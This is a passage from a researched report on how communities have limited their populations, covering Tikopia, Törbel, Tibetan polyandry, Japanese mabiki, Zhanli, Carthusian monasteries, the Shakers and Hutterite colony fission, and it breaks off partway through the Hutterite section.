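The anthropologist Judith Macdonald, who worked among Tikopians in 1979–80, found another reason for caution. A Tikopian nurse spent an hour telling her about traditional childbirth, then finished with "at least, that's what Raymond said." Macdonald's essay *The Tikopia and "What Raymond Said"* (2000) takes its title from the remark and discusses how Tikopians and later researchers had absorbed Raymond Firth's books. It describes people who treated Firth as the authority on their own families. One woman, who could not read, knew which of his books contained the story of her grandfather's arrival.

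Macdonald often recorded statements almost identical to ones that Firth had published fifty years earlier. Her supervisor marked passages in her thesis as unacknowledged quotations from Firth, and she had to explain that people had said the same things to her. She could not be sure whether they were repeating the books or still believed what their grandparents had believed. The second is quite likely, because few men and almost no women could read the books easily, and the island had changed less than most. But any account of the old limits that islanders gave after about 1940 is not independent evidence, and neither are the many retellings by people who have never been there.

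Macdonald also found that Tikopians had recast parts of their history so that they appeared more in control of it. By 1980 they told her that the chiefs had compared the religions in the Solomons and chosen the Anglicans, who made the fewest demands. Firth, however, had described a missionary who suspended young men from church for growing their hair and joining the old dances. In a popular story about taxes, the old chief covered his head with a cloth and three freak waves struck the government's boat. Macdonald listed the islanders' accounts of overpopulation and migration among those that might look like rationalisations.

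Dillon's report doesn't have this problem, because it dates from the 1820s, before Firth's work. But it supports only the claim that parents killed some infants and gave scarcity as the reason. The evidence for the chiefs' address, the ban on younger sons marrying and the limit of four children comes mainly from Firth. He was a careful observer who spoke the language and lived there for a year, and there is no particular reason to think he got them wrong, but his account is one man's description of one generation.

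### The mission and the growth in numbers

The Tikopians kept missionaries at a distance for half a century. Three French Catholic Marists went to the island in 1851–52 and disappeared, and nobody learned what happened to them. The Anglican Melanesian Mission first made contact in the late 1850s but could not settle a teacher there until 1907. He came from the Banks Islands to the south, married a Tikopian and stayed for life. About half the people were Christian by 1923. The encyclopedia entry *Tikopia Religion* records that three of the four chiefs still kept the old religion when Firth arrived in 1928, and that the last of them converted only in the mid-1950s.

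Macdonald describes how the mission's stricter rules on sex led to more births. The mission largely succeeded in banning casual sex among the unmarried, and it pressed couples who were sleeping together to marry. Previously, only married couples were permitted to have children, and families kept some of their members from marrying. They could no longer do this once the church expected every sexually active couple to marry. Missionaries also opposed abortion and infanticide.

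Firth came back in 1952 with a younger anthropologist, James Spillius, and found about 1,750 people where there had been about 1,280. In 1957 they and the demographer W. D. Borrie published a comparison of the censuses. The population had grown by 1.4% a year, a rate that doubles a population in about fifty years. Since very few people moved to Tikopia, births must have exceeded deaths by at least 14 a year for every thousand inhabitants.

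A rough calculation with invented figures suggests that the end of rationed marriage could have produced most of this growth without any change in the number of children couples had. In the earlier example, seven in ten women marry, each wife has four children, and seven in ten children grow up, so each woman leaves an average of 0.98 adult daughters. If nearly all women marry, that rises to 1.33, and with 28 years between generations the population grows by about 1% a year. If eight in ten children also survive, growth rises to about 1.5%.

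Other things were changing too:

- **Health.** Fewer deaths, especially of children, would have had the same effect as more marriages. But Firth wrote that the British government exercised its control only rarely until after the Second World War, so medicine is unlikely to explain much of the growth before the mid-1940s.
- **Peace and fewer voyages.** The colonial government tried to stop dangerous voyages, but Diamond reports that 81 men and three women still died at sea between 1929 and 1952. That is about 2.4 deaths a year per thousand people. Stopping every one would have added only a quarter of a percentage point to yearly growth, and fewer births than the number of men suggests, because many were bachelors.
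- **Labour recruiting.** Of twenty men taken to a plantation on Guadalcanal around 1900, only one survived. The government later exempted the island from recruiting, which saved some young men, but the numbers were small.
- **Trade.** Islanders bartered for steel tools and fishhooks, which must have made gardening and fishing easier. There was almost no way to earn money at home.
- **New crops.** Cassava, an American plant, is now a staple. The extra food would have mattered mainly if hunger had been holding numbers down.

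The mission is the most convincing explanation, because it changed the practice that had done most to limit births, and because the timing fits. Growth was slight in 1929, when only half the island was Christian, and rapid over the next generation. But two censuses are not enough to separate the mission's effect from those of other possible causes. A better test would be to compare Christian families with those who followed the old religion, since the two groups lived side by side for about thirty years on the same small island, with the same weather and tools. If the mission caused the growth, Christian families should have been larger. Firth's census recorded every person's name, village, house and family, so a demographer could still check.

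No European missionary ever settled on Tikopia. Melanesians ran the church at first, and ordained Tikopians ran it later. By 1929 many islanders had adopted the church's rules about sex and marriage over their families' rules, so an outside power did not simply abolish a working system. Younger sons may well have welcomed a religion that let them marry.

### Famine and the way out

Two cyclones struck Tikopia within about thirteen months in 1952 and 1953. Diamond reports that they destroyed half the crops. Firth lived through the beginning of the famine that followed, and his account of these years, *Social Change in Tikopia* (1959), discusses who was responsible for the famine.

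Population growth made the famine worse, but it was not the only cause. If a normal harvest had just been enough for 1,750 people, half of it would have given each of them 50% of what they needed, and the 1,280 people of 1929 would have had 68%. In Puleston and colleagues' model, death rates rise steeply as food falls from 68% to 50% of need, but people would still have been hungry at 68%. Only a population well below what the island could support in an ordinary year would have come through such a storm comfortably.

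Takács-Sánta and Bódi write that the islanders used their limiting practices more often during earlier droughts and storms. Some men put to sea to save food for their families, and others because they did not want to starve slowly. These responses to food shortage came only after hunger had begun, which is too late to count as self-regulation. The poorer families who kept younger sons single did act before hunger, so Tikopia seems to have had both self-regulation and responses to hunger.

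In 1953 the islanders had outside help that earlier generations lacked. The protectorate government sent food, and the chiefs wanted men to work on the plantations of Unilever, the soap and food company, so that there would be fewer people to feed and the workers could send food home. The company was reluctant because many of the Tikopian workers it tried in 1949 had died of malaria or been too unhappy to work. At the chiefs' request, Spillius explained the islanders' customs to the managers and persuaded them to try again. This time the workers got a church, land for their own gardens and flexible hours, and they did not have to work alongside men from Malaita, whose magic they feared. They soon outproduced the Malaitans, who had been the company's best workers.

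Permanent settlement followed. The Solomon Islands Historical Encyclopaedia's *Tikopia and Santa Ana Resettlement Scheme* reports that the company gave eighty acres at Nukufero, in the Russell Islands, where the first migrants arrived in 1956. It added another 125 acres in the 1960s, and by 1965 five hundred Tikopians lived there. Even with both grants, Nukufero had only about 0.17 hectares per settler, less than the 0.26 hectares per person on Tikopia in 1952, but the settlers could manage because they also had wages. A government scheme on the island of Makira gave settlers eight to ten acres each, with permanent title after three years' cultivation.

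By 1970, 40% of Tikopians lived elsewhere. Firth's entry puts the island's population at about 1,100 around 1980, with another 1,200 Tikopians in the settlements and around the capital, Honiara. The island's population had therefore fallen by more than a third since 1952, while the total number of Tikopians had grown from about 1,750 to 2,300, or roughly 1% a year. The island's population fell because Tikopians had a real opportunity to live elsewhere, not because they had gone back to limiting births as strictly as before. That opportunity depended on a colonial government and a company with land to spare.

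Emigration put more of the burden of limiting the population on women. The men who left often married women from other islands, and Macdonald found in 1980 that only one in three girls on Tikopia could expect to marry. Women could gain status only through marriage. Single women took over work once forbidden to them, such as climbing coconut palms and sometimes paddling canoes, but this did not give them any of the men's standing. Macdonald thought it was leading men to define women's place more strictly. Her doctoral thesis, *Women of Tikopia* (1991), paid special attention to the difference between married and unmarried women. Before the mission, poor families had kept younger sons from marrying, which left some women without husbands. By 1980 most girls were likely to stay single, although no chief or father had decided this.

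### The reported ceiling of 1,115

In *Collapse*, Diamond wrote that the chiefs now allow only 1,115 people to live on Tikopia. If so, this would be the island's clearest self-chosen limit so far, with a specific number, a known authority and, presumably, some means of enforcement. Unlike the older practices, it would limit residence rather than births.

The claim is hard to trace because *Collapse* has reading lists but no notes for individual statements. Firth's entry puts the population at close to 1,100 in about 1980 and explains it by emigration, without mentioning a ceiling. Macdonald, who was there at about the same time and wrote about both migration and the chiefs' authority, mentions none in her essay either. People who set a limit usually choose a round number, and 1,115 looks more like the result of a count. Somebody may have reported the number of residents, and a later writer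 may have mistaken it for a limit. That is a guess, and the chiefs may have adopted a limit after 1980.

City Population's *Tikopia* lists census counts of 1,346 people in 1999, 1,285 in 2009 and 1,060 in 2019. The first two, taken before and after Diamond's book was published, are well above the supposed limit of 1,115. But these figures are for an administrative ward. If the ward also includes Anuta, a smaller island 112 kilometres away with about 300 people, Tikopia itself was under the limit each time. The counts therefore neither confirm nor refute the limit.

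Tikopia's population evidently stays down today because many people grow up on the island and then leave, men more often than women. Between 1999 and 2019, the ward's population fell by 21% while the country's grew by 76%. Yet in 2019 the ward had 390 children under 15 and only 590 people between 15 and 64, so women there must still have been having well over two children each. There were 85 males for every 100 females. A reserve could cap its population this way for as long as other places accepted the people over the limit, but a reserve with nowhere outside it would have to limit births.

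### Why Mangaia went another way

Kirch compared Tikopia with Mangaia, in the Cook Islands, in a 1997 essay on what island histories might teach about global change. The two peoples had related ancestors, crops and customs, and both damaged their islands early on by burning forest and killing off birds. Tikopians then built their planted forest and limited births. On Mangaia the cleared hills turned into fernland that grew little food, and the tribes fought over the small area of irrigated taro in the valley bottoms. Chiefs who won a war redistributed the land and offered human sacrifices. Takács-Sánta and Bódi also contrast the two islands, and name Mangaia and Easter Island as places where war was an accepted way to keep the population down.

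Geology explains part of the difference. Tikopia's volcano is young and its soil is still fertile, while Mangaia's volcano is many millions of years old and rain has washed most of the nutrients out of the soil. Planted forest would probably have done poorly on the Mangaian hills whatever the people there decided. Kirch also thought size might matter. Mangaia covers about 52 square kilometres, large enough for people in one valley to treat those in the next as enemies. On Tikopia everyone knew everyone, and a shortage anywhere soon affected them all.

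The contrast with Mangaia is less clear than it looks, because Tikopia also had a massacre and an expulsion. In the early 1700s Tikopians may have behaved much like Mangaians, on an island a tenth of the size. The islands differ in soil, area and history, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered. But if Kirch is right about size, Tikopia's example would apply best to groups of about a thousand, whose members can see when a neighbour has more children than his orchards can feed. A reserve of a million people would not work like that unless it were divided into many small communities, and those might fight one another over land, as people in Mangaia's valleys did.

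## Villages that tied marriage and births to land

A village can limit births without forbidding anyone to have a child if it has a fixed number of farms and couples, by custom, marry only once they have a farm. Some mountain villages in Switzerland and the Himalayas worked roughly like this. Their records are fuller than Tikopia's because priests wrote down marriages and deaths and tax officials listed households. The custom slowed growth a good deal, but most of these populations kept growing.

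### Farms and surplus adults

Suppose a valley has 100 holdings, with one couple on each, and nobody can clear more land. Each couple has five children, three of whom grow up, so the next generation has 150 men and 150 women. Only 100 couples can take over a holding. The other 50 men and 50 women must stay single or leave. The 100 new couples again have 500 children, or about 17 births a year over a thirty-year generation. Births would stay at that level even if the valley held twice as many single adults.

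If an epidemic empties twenty holdings, twenty couples who expected to wait can marry at once, and births recover. When the holdings are full again, couples go back to waiting, so the population regulates itself without a target.

The custom limits births more firmly than it limits population. With 17 births a year, the valley's population would level off at about 580 if people lived to 35 on average, and at about 1,170 if they lived to 70 and the single people stayed. Better medicine also leaves more people without a holding. If four children in five survived to adulthood instead of three, 200 of the 400 adults in each generation would have none.

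Families can deal with the surplus in other ways, and the choice decides who goes without:

| What families do | Marriages in the next generation | Men left over | Women left over | Newborns those couples raise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some children marry, the rest stay single or leave | 100 | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Brothers share one wife | 100 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Parents raise only enough children to fill the holdings | 100 | 0 | 0 | about 330 |
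| Heirs divide the holdings | 150 | 0 | 0 | 750 |

Dividing the holdings removes the limit. The average family would have two-thirds as much land after one generation and less than half after two.

The limit also fails if people can make a living without land. In *Patterns of Marriage in a Swiss Alpine Village*, the anthropologist Robert Netting cites the countryside around Zürich, where cottage industry let peasants' sons and daughters marry earlier and the number of rural households grew quickly. On some English manors in the thirteenth century, by contrast, an heir could not get permission to marry until he had the land, and siblings who stayed on the holding had to remain single. The manor court enforced these rules, so they were partly the landlord's.

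### Törbel

Törbel stands on a slope about 1,500 metres up in the Swiss canton of Valais. According to House of Switzerland's *The Swiss village that changed ecology*, it has 481 inhabitants, more than 80% of whom were born there. Its records go back about 350 years, which drew Netting to it. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024), he spent fourteen months in the village in 1970 and 1971 and returned in 1974 and 1977. He traced the marriages of 885 men and 896 women between 1667 and 1974, and his book *Balancing on an Alp* (1981) became the best-known study of the village.

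Only citizens of Törbel could use the village's forest and its high summer pasture, the alp, and citizenship passed from father to son. Outsiders who bought land there did not gain a share of the commons. A man who emigrated lost his share, at least until the twentieth century. About 85% of the people who stayed in the village married someone else from Törbel.

In Törbel, a rule that Netting dated to 1517 allowed a citizen to send only as many cows to the alp as he could feed through the winter. Winter hay came from private meadows, so a family's use of the common pasture depended on how much land it owned. A young couple with no meadow could not get started by grazing cows on the commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later drew on Törbel for her design principles for lasting commons, but the fodder rule restricted cows and limited the number of people only by making it hard to live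 there without land.

In Törbel, all the children, daughters included, inherited roughly equal shares of the family farm when their parents died or retired, and a couple built up a farm by combining the husband's share with the wife's. In the invented valley, three heirs would each get a third of a holding, and a couple would start with two-thirds. A sibling who stayed single would keep the last third, which would normally go to nephews and nieces, so celibacy reunited land that inheritance had split.

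Over the whole period men first married at about 31 on average and women at about 28. Netting worked out what became of the children of each resident family:

| Parents married | Families traced | Births per family | Children who reached 20 | Children who married | Adult children who stayed single | Children who emigrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–49 | 147 | 3.84 | 1.86 | 1.45 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
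| 1750–99 | 105 | 4.69 | 2.84 | 2.26 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 1800–49 | 160 | 4.88 | 3.09 | 2.20 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 1850–99 | 160 | 5.07 | 3.22 | 2.16 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| 1900–49 | 157 | 5.66 | 4.46 | 3.13 | 1.33 | 2.38 |

From 1800 onwards, couples formed about 160 resident families in each half-century, although many more of their children were reaching adulthood. This is close to what a fixed number of holdings would produce. Emigration eventually did the most to keep the number of families down. If the emigrants left as adults, more than half of the grown children of families formed in 1900–49 emigrated, and about 2.1 per family stayed in the village, slightly fewer than the 2.3 of the previous century.

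Villagers also limited marriage more strictly as the village filled up. The share of adult children who never married rose from 20% among families formed in 1750–99 to 33% a century later, and women's average age at marriage rose from 27 to 29. This is good evidence of a response to crowding, and it covers several dates, unlike the evidence for Tikopia.

But the response did not keep the population stable. Between 1750 and 1899, about 2.2 children per family married, more than enough to replace their parents, though some of them moved away. Births per family also rose in every period. Netting thought the potato, which the villagers took up in the eighteenth century, helped feed the larger population. The earliest figures are less reliable because he could not trace 0.76 of the 3.84 children born per family in 1700–49, and some of those children may have grown up and left.

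His account of why people waited to marry is plausible, but he only partly tested it. Among men, 44% married after their fathers had died, and men with no living brothers or sisters married a year and a half earlier than others. Young men without land could also marry older women who had already inherited, and most grooms under 25 did. But three factors together explained only about a fifth of the variation in marriage age: whether a person's parents were alive, how many siblings had already married and whether the person emigrated. He did not include how much land each family owned, which would have been the most direct test.

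About 25% of men and 22% of women stayed single, whether they were first-born or eighth-born. This was fairer than on Tikopia, where family heads told younger sons not to marry. Age at marriage did depend on the order in which siblings married, especially for women. A woman who was the fifth or later of her siblings to marry did so about three and a half years later than average, often because she was looking after her parents. Parents could also delay their sons' marriages. Netting heard about five brothers who carried guests and supplies by mule and handed all their earnings to their father. The family built a large house with the savings, and in 1921 all five married on the same day, aged between 29 and 39.

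The villagers deliberately limited the numbers of cows and citizens. Inheritance, the closed commons and the lack of other work limited births, and nothing in Netting's account suggests that the villagers chose a population size. Friedl and Ellis (1976), in *Celibacy, Late Marriage and Potential Mates in a Swiss Isolate*, similarly linked late marriage and celibacy in another Alpine community to its inheritance rules and to religious beliefs about birth control. Where the church forbade contraception, putting off marriage was the main respectable way to have fewer children.

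### Brothers who shared a wife

Tibetan-speaking families in Limi, a high valley in northwest Nepal, kept their farms whole by having brothers marry the same woman, a practice called fraternal polyandry. The brothers worked the farm together, treated all the children as their own and left a single set of heirs. If each brother had married separately, their children would have had competing claims to the land. In one village, barley grew only between about 3,930 and 4,050 metres, because frost and snow destroyed it above that. Clearing a new field meant digging out boulders to a depth of more than half a metre.

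The custom greatly reduced births because it left many women unmarried. Goldstein reports in *When Brothers Share a Wife* that polyandrous marriages in Limi averaged 2.35 husbands per wife in 1974, and that 31% of women aged 20 to 49 were unmarried. Some of these women lived with their parents or worked as servants, and others became nuns. Half of the unmarried women had at least one child, since people tolerated discreet affairs, but they averaged only 0.7 children, compared with 3.3 for married women.

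These figures give an average of about 2.5 children for all women in the age group. If the unmarried women had married and had as many children as the wives, the average would have been 3.3, so polyandry was cutting births by about a quarter by leaving some women unmarried. This is a rough estimate because many of the women were still young enough to have more children. Wives with three husbands did not have noticeably fewer children than wives with one. *Fraternal Polyandry and Fertility in a High Himalayan Valley in Northwest Nepal* (Goldstein 1976) describes the effect on population growth as "unperceived and unintended".

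Tibetans told Goldstein that brothers shared a wife because it kept the farm together and gave them a better standard of living. The custom was most common among families with land, so Goldstein rejected an eighteenth-century Jesuit's view that Tibetans did it to avoid starving. Brothers in poor families, which had little to divide, more often married separately. The landed families, like the Nambudiri Brahmins, were protecting an estate.

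Outside powers also had a part in tying marriage to land. In Tibet before the 1950s, peasants belonged to estates held by aristocrats, monasteries or the government in Lhasa, and a household often owed its lord one worker a day for most of the year. A family with three brothers could send one to the lord and another to the herds, while the third traded. *The Zurkhang (zur khang; Adjunct House) in 1950s Kyidrong* (Childs 2022) describes a district of southern Tibet where each household had one marriage per generation and unmarried women lived in small houses attached to the main one.

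Polyandry did not necessarily keep Tibetan populations level. In an earlier study of the same district (also spelled Kyirong), *Polyandry and population growth in a historical Tibetan society*, Childs (2003) used a register of taxpaying households from 1958, when the Tibetan government still ran the district. He estimated past births from the children living in each household. Women had borne an average of 4.4 children over the previous fifteen years, and the population was growing by about 0.5% a year.

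That growth rate depends on mortality, which Childs had to estimate. In *Mortality, Fertility, and Population Growth in Historical Tibet*, Spoorenberg (2019) calculates how many children per woman would replace a generation at different levels of mortality. If life expectancy was 32.5 years, women needed 4.0 children each, and Kyirong was growing. If it was 27.5, they needed 4.6, and Kyirong was shrinking slightly. For Tibetans as a whole, Spoorenberg estimates a life expectancy of about 32 years, with 4.5 to 5.0 children per woman in the 1940s. He relied partly on the memories of women in China's 1982 census, who may have left out children who had died. He allowed for this, and growth is still the likelier result.

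Politics has made the question harder to study. Supporters of China's intervention in Tibet in 1951 have claimed that Tibet's population had been falling since the eighteenth century, partly because of polyandry, and that Chinese rule rescued it. Opponents have said that the population was flourishing. The local studies don't support a decline. Goldstein (1981), in *New perspectives on Tibetan fertility and population decline*, had already found fertility in Limi high enough for slow growth. Polyandry can slow growth without stopping it, so Childs and Goldstein agree more than a brief summary of their findings would suggest.

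This arrangement was hardest on women, although some men also did badly out of it. Younger brothers had to defer to the eldest, and one who left to marry on his own received little land. But he still had a choice, and if he stayed he had a wife, children and a share in a prosperous farm. Women traditionally had little or no say in their marriages. *"Excess Women"*, a study of two ethnic Tibetan communities in Nepal by Haddix and Gurung, describes the high rate of spinsterhood as a by-product of polyandry.

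### Small families in eastern Japan

In eastern Japan, many eighteenth-century peasant couples avoided having surplus heirs by killing newborns they did not want. The practice was known as *mabiki*, after the thinning of rice seedlings. The historian Fabian Drixler reconstructed its history in *Mabiki* (2013), largely from village registers. He found that couples in parts of the region raised only two or three children, and that their neighbours might think four too many.

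The registers seldom record the killings. Historians infer them from small families and from signs that parents chose the sex of their children, such as when couples with two sons were unusually likely to have a daughter next. Nobody can tell from the registers whether a particular baby was killed or died naturally, so estimates for a whole region are more reliable than claims about one family.

These parents cared more about their family's future than about the number of people in the village. A household needed an heir, and perhaps a second child in case the first died, but it had little to give the others. The shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan until 1868, had restricted the division of small farms since 1673. According to Drixler, parents who killed infants believed they were acting responsibly towards the children they kept.

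Unlike Törbel's marriage customs, this practice did not ease when land became plentiful. Villages shrank and fields went out of cultivation, yet many couples kept their families small. If couples raised three children and one in three died before marrying, the remaining two would replace their parents but not make up for people who never married or who left for the towns. The population fell as a side effect of these deliberate household decisions.

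The domain lords, who governed most of the region under the shogun, lived on taxes from the villages, and empty farms paid none, so they wanted villagers to have more children. Some had officials register pregnancies, paid families to raise more children and distributed pictures showing mothers who killed their babies as demons. The population began growing again in the nineteenth century, and by 1925 women in the region were having nearly six children each. The lords' payments and threats may have contributed, but preachers and reformers were also changing how people thought about newborns. Both efforts went on for decades in the same places, so it is hard to say how much effect each had.

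### The oath at Zhanli

Zhanli, a Dong minority village in Guizhou province in southwest China, may be the only case here in which a whole village set out to limit its population. According to popular accounts, villagers gather twice a year and swear to keep their families small. A couple's rice land determines how many children they may have. In a common version, a couple with enough paddy to harvest 50 shoulder-loads may have two children, and a couple with 30 loads may have one. With all the paddy land taken, a rule like this would cap the total number of children in the village, and couples would understand the reason for the limit.

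The evidence that the village has kept its rule for centuries is poor. The usual figures, 729 people in 1990 and 762 in 2003, appear mainly in journalism and promotional writing. Even if they are right, they show only that the population grew 0.3% a year over thirteen years. The general idea is still believable, because Dong villages have long governed themselves through covenants that everyone helps make.

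Both counts also come from a period when the Chinese state was limiting births nationwide. A national campaign in the 1970s for later marriage, longer gaps between births and fewer children coincided with a fall in fertility from about six births per woman to 2.75. Minorities often had looser limits, but the policy reached them too. Shi's *少数民族地区实行计划生育的基本特征* describes a 1991 survey of minorities by the state's family planning commission, which included Dong people in neighbouring Guangxi. Zhou's *瑶族的计生政策与民族交融* (2003), on policy towards the Yao minority, quotes the national law of 2001, which required minorities to practise birth planning under rules that each province would set. If a provincial rule and the village oath both allowed two children, the headcount would look the same whichever rule couples were obeying.

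The word "self-government" doesn't distinguish a village's own birth limits from state birth planning. Mu (2003), in *论计划生育村民自治的运行机制*, promoted "villager self-government" in birth planning as a reform of the state system, in which villagers would organise themselves in line with party and state plans. An old village that limited its own births would have made an excellent example for officials at the time, so they had a reason to publicise Zhanli and perhaps to tidy up its history. This does not show that they invented the oath.

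Nearly every couple in Zhanli is said to have one son and one daughter thanks to a secret herb, which is very hard to believe. About half of all two-child families would have one of each by chance, so a rate near 100% would need another explanation, such as adoption, false reporting or the killing of newborns of the unwanted sex. Infanticide is a real possibility in the area. Luo (2012), in *侗族人口出生性别比及其社会基础*, studied one Dong village in southeast Guizhou and described the drowning or abandonment of baby girls among the Dong there as fairly common. Luo traced the preference for boys to the need for male farm labour, parents' reliance on sons in old age and neighbours' suspicion of families without sons. Killing girls for these reasons would leave too many boys rather than give every family one of each, so Luo's findings don't explain the claim about Zhanli. They do mean that an oath to have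 few children could have led to the deaths of some girls.

Household registers from before the 1970s, if any survive, would be the best way to test whether couples in Zhanli already had fewer children than couples in nearby Dong villages without an oath, and whether couples with less rice land had fewer than those with more.

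## Monasteries and communes that control membership

A celibate monastery can limit its numbers by deciding whom to admit. If it admits nobody, it shrinks whenever a member dies or leaves. A village cannot reverse its growth so quickly, because the children it already has will grow up and have children of their own. Some communes control births as well as admission, while others let families grow freely and divide the community when it gets too big.

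In a community of steady size, the number of members equals the number who join each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. A house of thirteen monks who each stay for thirty years needs a new monk about every two years and four months. A commune of a hundred people who stay for five years on average needs twenty newcomers a year. If the group is celibate, all its new members must be born to people outside it.

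### Thirteen monks

The Carthusians are a Catholic order of hermits whose first house, the Grande Chartreuse, dates from 1084 and stands in the mountains near Grenoble. Each monk lives alone in a cell, while lay brothers, who originally lived lower down the mountain, do most of the practical work. In the 1120s the fifth prior, Guigo I, wrote down the customs of the house. According to Ginex's translation, *The Consuetudines of Guigo I, 5th Prior of the Carthusian Order*, he limited the house to thirteen monks and sixteen lay brothers. It could take a fourteenth monk if he was so useful and upright that it might never find another like him, and it could afford him.

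Guigo limited the size of the community because he had a horror of begging and wandering, and thought a larger one would have to do both. He counted only what the house could get from its own farming and cattle, and left out gifts because they might stop. If later monks could not live on the land even in small numbers, he advised them to reduce their numbers further. For the same reason, the house did not feed its guests' horses or run an almshouse.

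This was a clearer self-chosen limit than anything on Tikopia or in Törbel, since it had a number, a written reason and a prior who could turn people away. But thirteen is the number of Christ and his apostles, and medieval orders often founded a house with an abbot and twelve monks, so Guigo probably didn't work it out from the harvest. He also thought a way of life was better if it admitted few people, so he might have wanted a small house even on rich land.

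Guigo admitted that the house already had more lay brothers than its limit of sixteen, because some had grown too old and weak to work and it had taken in others to replace them. He planned to let the extra places lapse as the old men died. Peter the Venerable, the abbot of Cluny, later put the number at eighteen and a few servants, according to Catholic Online. Any community that limits its numbers has difficulty replacing workers when its members live long after they stop working.

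The lay brothers also had less say in decisions. On serious matters the prior called the monks together and heard them all before making the decision himself, and the customs do not mention lay brothers at these meetings. A lay brother's vow allowed the house to bring him back by force if he ran away. Ginex interprets this clause as protecting him, because it kept him under church courts, which were more lenient than civil ones. When a runaway asked to return, the prior considered how many brothers the house already had, and a man he refused could go to another religious house.

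The order as a whole could keep growing because donors gave land for new houses. Some donors endowed double houses for about twice the usual number of monks.

### Trent's rule on income

In December 1563 the Council of Trent, an assembly of Catholic bishops, gave a similar rule to monasteries and convents generally. Its decree, in *The Twenty-Fifth Session*, set no number but allowed each house only as many people as it could "conveniently" support from its revenues or customary alms. Because alms counted, a convent in a generous town could be larger than one with the same land elsewhere. Guigo would have thought this reliance on alms unsafe. Anyone founding a new house needed the local bishop's permission.

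By this report's definitions, the limit was largely imposed from outside, since bishops made it and most monks and nuns had no vote at the council. But a few heads of orders did vote, and members had promised obedience to the church. The council also required houses to elect their superiors by secret ballot.

The decree protected people much better before they took vows than after. Nobody could take vows before the age of sixteen or without a year's trial. Until a novice took her vows, the house could accept nothing from her property except payment for her food and clothing, so that she could afford to leave. After her vows, she could not leave the building even briefly without a reason the bishop accepted, and the council told Christian princes to help enforce this.

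Many women had little choice about becoming nuns. Noble families in Italian cities usually paid a much smaller dowry to a convent than to a husband, so they placed daughters in convents to keep their estates together. The historian Jutta Sperling estimated that more than half of Venice's patrician women were in convents in 1581. Tibetan families with one marriage per generation also had daughters who became nuns. A full convent could often still take a girl whose family paid a larger dowry, so a limit that depends on income is easier for the rich to get around.

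### The Shakers

The Shakers grew out of a small religious group in Manchester. Their leader, Ann Lee, came to believe that sexual desire was the root of most evil, and took eight followers to America in 1774. Their successors lived in villages and owned almost everything in common. Men and women shared buildings but slept on opposite sides and used separate stairs. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *The Shakers Timeline* puts their peak at 4,000 to 4,500 people in the middle of the nineteenth century, in more than twenty villages. The Christian Century gives a figure of as many as 6,000.

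Since members had no children, every new Shaker had to come from outside. According to the Enfield Shaker Museum, newcomers included converts, whole families, widows with nowhere else to go, orphans, and children whose fathers had remarried. Children made up a large share of some villages. In 1840 the small village of Tyringham, Massachusetts, had about a hundred members, and more than 40% were indentured children, whose parents or guardians had signed them over until they came of age.

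Few of these children stayed past eighteen, and adults also came and went. In *The "Not-So-Faithful" Believers*, Stein (1997) used village journals to show how constant this movement was, and thought it likely that more people had been Shakers briefly than for a long time. One man left with his two boys because he disliked haymaking late in the afternoon. Another confessed to lying about the Shakers, came back, left again, and within two months was begging to return.

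Stein cites the economic historian John Murray, who found that by the mid-nineteenth century the Shakers were attracting less literate recruits, while literate members were more likely to leave. A community that depends on recruits can lose its most capable members this way even while its numbers hold steady.

Members could leave on good terms. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vanishing Shakers Leave Lasting Legacy*, a couple who wanted to marry left with a blessing, a sack of flour, a horse and $100. But full members had signed their property over to the community, and parents could also lose their children. Mary Dyer joined a New Hampshire village with her family around 1810 and decided to leave after a year or so. Her husband and the village leaders stopped her from taking her two youngest children, and she spent the next three decades fighting the Shakers in court, in the legislature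 and in print.

The figures for the twentieth century come mainly from the Association of Statisticians of American Religious Bodies' *United Society of Believers (Shakers)*. Its series gives 1,250 for 1920, almost certainly a mistake, since it gives 367 for 1917 and 250 for 1925.

| Date | Shakers |
|---|---|
| About 1850 | 4,000–4,500 |
| 1906 | 516 |
| 1916 | 367 |
| 1926 | 192 |
| 1943 | 70 |
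| 2019 | 2 |
| November 2026 | 2, and a novice |

Shaker membership fell by an average of nearly 4% a year up to 1906 and more than 5% a year from then until 1943. Only 26 of the 192 members counted in the 1926 religious census, which American Religious Ecologies reproduces, were men. Shaker leaders had long moved people to villages that needed them (Paterwic 2008), but this could not raise the total membership.

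Celibacy alone doesn't explain the Shakers' collapse, because the Carthusians are celibate too and have lasted more than nine hundred years. They can recruit from Catholic families, who raise their children in the same faith and have sometimes been proud to see a son become a monk. The Shakers had no surrounding community of believers who married and had children, so they had to convert outsiders in every generation. This became harder when factories and cities offered young people other ways to live.

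Eldress Emma King and the other Shaker sisters at Canterbury, New Hampshire, also stopped accepting new members, in 1957 according to the Los Angeles Times or in 1963 according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, which calls the decision "institutional suicide". The other surviving Shaker village, Sabbathday Lake in Maine, kept admitting people and lost its payments from the Shakers' trust fund. Canterbury's last sister died in 1992.

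Sister June Carpenter of Sabbathday Lake died in November 2026, aged 88. The Los Angeles Times' *Sister June Carpenter, one of the few remaining Shakers, dies in Maine* (2026) lists the remaining Shakers as Brother Arnold Hadd, Sister April Baxter, who joined in 2025, and a novice, Mac Imes. Later that month, WAMC's *Hancock Shaker Village CEO on departure, legacy* (2026) also counted two members. Baxter, the newest full member, came from another community that has to recruit. She had spent three years in an Episcopal convent before moving to the village, the Sun Journal reported.

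### How Hutterite colonies divide

The Hutterites are Anabaptists, Protestants who baptise only adults, and they have held property in common for most of the time since the sixteenth century. About 1,265 of them moved from Russia to what is now South Dakota in the 1870s, and 443 of these chose to live in communal colonies. In the standard study of their descendants, published in 1953, Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer found that the communal population grew from 443 in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, almost entirely through births. That is about 4.3% a year, enough to double the population every sixteen or seventeen years.

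Hutterite couples married in their early twenties and rejected birth control. *High Fertility of Old Colony Mennonites in Mexico* (Felt, Ridley and colleagues, 1990) gives a median of 10.4 live births for Hutterite women over 45. Because the colonies shared everything, parents of ten children were no poorer than their childless neighbours.

Each colony nevertheless stayed small, because it divided when it reached roughly 130 to 150 people. This is fission, the planned division of a full community into two. The anthropologist John Hostetter described how it worked:

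1. The colony saves for years, then buys land for a daughter colony and puts up houses and barns.
2. The leaders draw up two lists of families with a similar mix of ages, sexes and skills, and a preacher heads each list.
3. In some colonies the members pack without knowing who will leave, and a draw settles which list goes.
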